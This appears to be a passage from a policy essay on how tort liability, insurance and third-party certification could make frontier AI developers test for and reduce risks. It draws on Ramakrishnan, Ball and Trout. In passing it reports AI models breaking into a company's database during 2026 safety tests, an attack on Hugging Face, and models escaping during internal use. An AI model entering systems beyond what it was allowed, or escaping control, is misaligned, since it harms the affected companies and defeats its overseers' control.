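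Developers are good candidates for liability because of what they know about their models, but that knowledge is useful only if they look for dangers. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from looking. Test results can help victims prove that a model caused their injury. They can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages.

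Suppose a test costs $1 million and would improve a model in ways worth $3 million to its developer. It would also reduce the harm the model does from $15 million to $10 million.

| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | $15 million | $10 million |
| Share of the harm that victims can prove | 20% | 80% |
| Damages the developer pays | $3 million | $8 million |
| Developer's gain from the test, minus its cost | $0 | $2 million |

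With no liability, the developer runs the test because it gains $2 million. With liability, the test also adds $5 million to the developer's damages, so the developer doesn't run it. The result would be different if courts excused developers that tested their models properly, as they might under negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts that a record of testing can help a developer prove it was careful, but the same record helps the victim's lawyers.

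Makers of other dangerous products have this problem too, but regulators can often order them to test. Few such orders exist for AI, although society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would at most partly solve the problem, because evidence of misconduct would still increase the damages, and proof that the model caused the harm would cost the developer even more.

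Liability can even encourage a developer to publish its model's weights, because the developer then has no logs that could connect it to a cyberattack. Under negligence, though, a court might decide that publishing the weights was careless.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI searched their records for incidents despite the legal risk. But they began searching after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, when failing to look would have been hard to defend. The searches are therefore weaker evidence of what a developer does when nobody suspects anything.

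Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
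| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the $10 million programme, which costs it $60 million in all. Ramakrishnan writes that a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive programmes. This is true of the $50 million programme, if courts would excuse a developer that adopted it, but not of the $200 million one, because a developer that spends nothing on safety expects to lose only $100 million. A developer that cared only about its own money would never choose the best programme under either rule.

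Insolvency can also make a developer more reckless after an accident. If the developer expects to owe more than it has, it has little left to lose and may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone if they did not investigate or disclose the incident, or did not employ independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable in the worst cases. Such laws would apply only after harm, but a company's lawyers would probably advise it to hire an auditor before any harm occurs. He doubts that these laws would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

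### What victims of AI can claim

Existing law gives some victims no grounds to sue. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it. The company may spend a lot of money investigating and protecting itself, but under American tort law it generally cannot recover that money from the developer. Some of the break-ins during safety tests in 2026 look much like this example.

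U.S. law is also unsettled on whether an AI model is a "product" that product liability covers. Even if it is, product liability may not apply to a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally, because the developer hasn't sold it. Negligence can cover that case, which is one reason Ramakrishnan relies on it.

The European Union has answered the first question by treating software, including AI systems, as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim.

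These rules solve part of the tracing problem by helping people who know which system hurt them but can't explain what went wrong inside it, though they do much less for people who don't know which developer to sue. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a hospital or a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis for its claim. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is excluded too.

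### Turning a distant loss into this year's bill

Insurance can make a company care about an accident that its managers don't expect to see. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a $40 million security programme would halve that chance. A manager who expects to leave before any accident may be tempted to skip the programme. But if an insurer covers the whole loss at its expected cost, the programme cuts this year's premium from $200 million to $100 million.

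An insurer can also require its customers to take precautions. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would lose money if one exploded. A public inspector who misses a defect doesn't bear that loss. An inspector who has seen thousands of boilers may also know more about why they explode than the owner does, and the insurer can refuse cover until the owner makes repairs.

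Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell which developers are careful. If it can't check whether a developer runs the security programme, it has to charge the same premium either way, so a developer that spends $40 million on the programme saves nothing on its premium. Because the insurer pays for any accident, a developer that could have covered the damage with its own money then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

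Insurers that cover losses from hacking and data breaches eventually imposed some discipline on their customers' security, but mostly after the damage was done. For years they relied heavily on questionnaires that revealed little about a company's security. Past claims were a poor guide because attackers kept changing their methods, and an insurer that demanded expensive improvements could lose the customer to a rival. After large losses from ransomware around 2020, insurers raised prices and began to insist on basic protections, such as a second form of identification at login.

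Lawsuits made it harder for cyber insurers to learn which precautions work. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), found that companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a breach to keep its findings out of court, and that the lawyers may discourage a written report, which leaves the insurer with less evidence. Ramakrishnan fears a similar problem for AI.

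### Why insurers cover the wrong AI risks

AI has many of the features that made cyber insurance difficult. Models change every few months, so insurers can learn little about next year's claims from last year's. A fault in one popular model could also affect thousands of businesses at once, and an insurer can absorb 1,000 unrelated claims spread over several years more easily than 1,000 that arrive together.

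Some insurers have responded by limiting their exposure. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A deployer that discovers it has no cover may question the AI's developer more closely, but nobody inspects the deployer's AI on an insurer's behalf.

Other companies have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers can price this kind of failure because it happens often enough for them to estimate its frequency. But buyers would notice and complain about such failures anyway, so insurance adds less here than it would for failures that are harder to insure.

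Developers that couldn't pay for a catastrophe have little reason to insure against one, and the richest developers can cover smaller accidents themselves. Trout therefore argues that insurance will discipline frontier developers only with legal intervention. One option in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is a carefully designed requirement to insure against catastrophes but not everyday errors. It would encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurance subsidiary that covers only that developer.

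A mutual insurer could solve part of the measurement problem. If five developers had to pay for one another's accidents, each would want to inspect the other four and would have the expertise to do so. But they would also have a reason to agree on lax standards if governments or victims would bear most of the loss above the policy limit. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in a mandate, although that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

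A law that makes developers buy insurance binds them before any harm occurs, so it is regulation, even if a private insurer decides what they must do to get coverage. The Texas rule that made oil producers insure against environmental damage was regulation of this kind, and it worked. But Texas insurers could learn from a long record of wells, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

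### Who pays the certifier?

William Merrill founded the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894, when electric lighting was new and worried fire insurers. UL tested electrical equipment, and manufacturers could put its mark on products that passed. The mark met the condition that buyers can judge safety, because a householder who knew nothing about wiring could look for it.

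Manufacturers paid for the tests, which might have tempted UL to be lenient. But its early support came from fire insurers, who would have to pay if approved products burned down houses, so it had a strong reason not to approve dangerous ones. Much of the demand for certification now also comes from public rules. American workplace rules, for instance, require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory, so UL's mark has become part of regulation for those products.

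A certifier that depends only on its clients has a weaker reason to be strict. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

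Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It also took place under a public regulator that required the audits. But it is strong evidence that the usual arrangement, in which a firm chooses and pays its own auditor, can lead to dishonest audits.

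AI evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when the developer doesn't pay them. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many independent testing groups, and suggests that some probably still own shares in those developers. The groups also rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, so they have a reason to avoid offending the developers.

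Testing was also easier for UL, which could overload a wire and see whether it caught fire. A certifier of frontier AI can test whether a model answers a particular dangerous question today, but it has no established test for whether the model will ever help cause a catastrophe.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so its audits aren't regulation. Their value to customers will depend on questions the Gujarat experiment raised, such as who appoints the auditors and whether anybody checks their work, and also on whether the auditors can publish bad results.

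### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers a legal reason to accept certification. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. If a developer met the standards, victims could not sue it in tort for harm users caused by misusing its models.

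Ball begins by arguing that lawsuits would let juries with no technical expertise set the standards for AI one case at a time, and that victims' lawyers would pursue the richest company involved instead of the most culpable. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A phone company doesn't have to compensate the victims of phone fraud, and he thinks making developers pay for every misuse of intelligence would be like making them pay for the misdeeds of civilisation.

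The comparison is weakened by a difference in what the companies can see. An electricity company can't tell whether a customer is running a fridge or forging banknotes, but a developer that runs its own model can often see what a user is asking for and refuse. Ball also notes that many of the companies with this protection from liability are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their example supports replacing liability with another form of oversight, so the case for private certification depends heavily on how strict the certifiers would be.

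Under the proposal, the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients. But if all the leading developers used the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

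A developer would also get no protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of a model. OpenAI could therefore still have been sued over the attack on Hugging Face. Ball also discusses limiting full protection to smaller harms, such as incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then still face the threat of lawsuits over the worst cases of misuse, which mostly hurt strangers whom customers won't pay to protect.

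The scheme isn't regulation in the strict sense because developers could decline certification, even though a public body would license the certifiers. It would come close if lawsuits became so expensive that no developer could afford to go uncertified. The more likely problem is that lawsuits over misuse would cost developers too little to make certification worthwhile. Suppose misuse of a model does $100 million of harm a year, but victims can trace only 5% of it to the developer. Protection from lawsuits is then worth about $5 million a year. If a certifier demanded $20 million of precautions a year, certification would cost the developer more than it saved, unless the certificate also brought in customers. Victims would have to trace at least a fifth of the harm to the developer for the protection alone to cover the cost.
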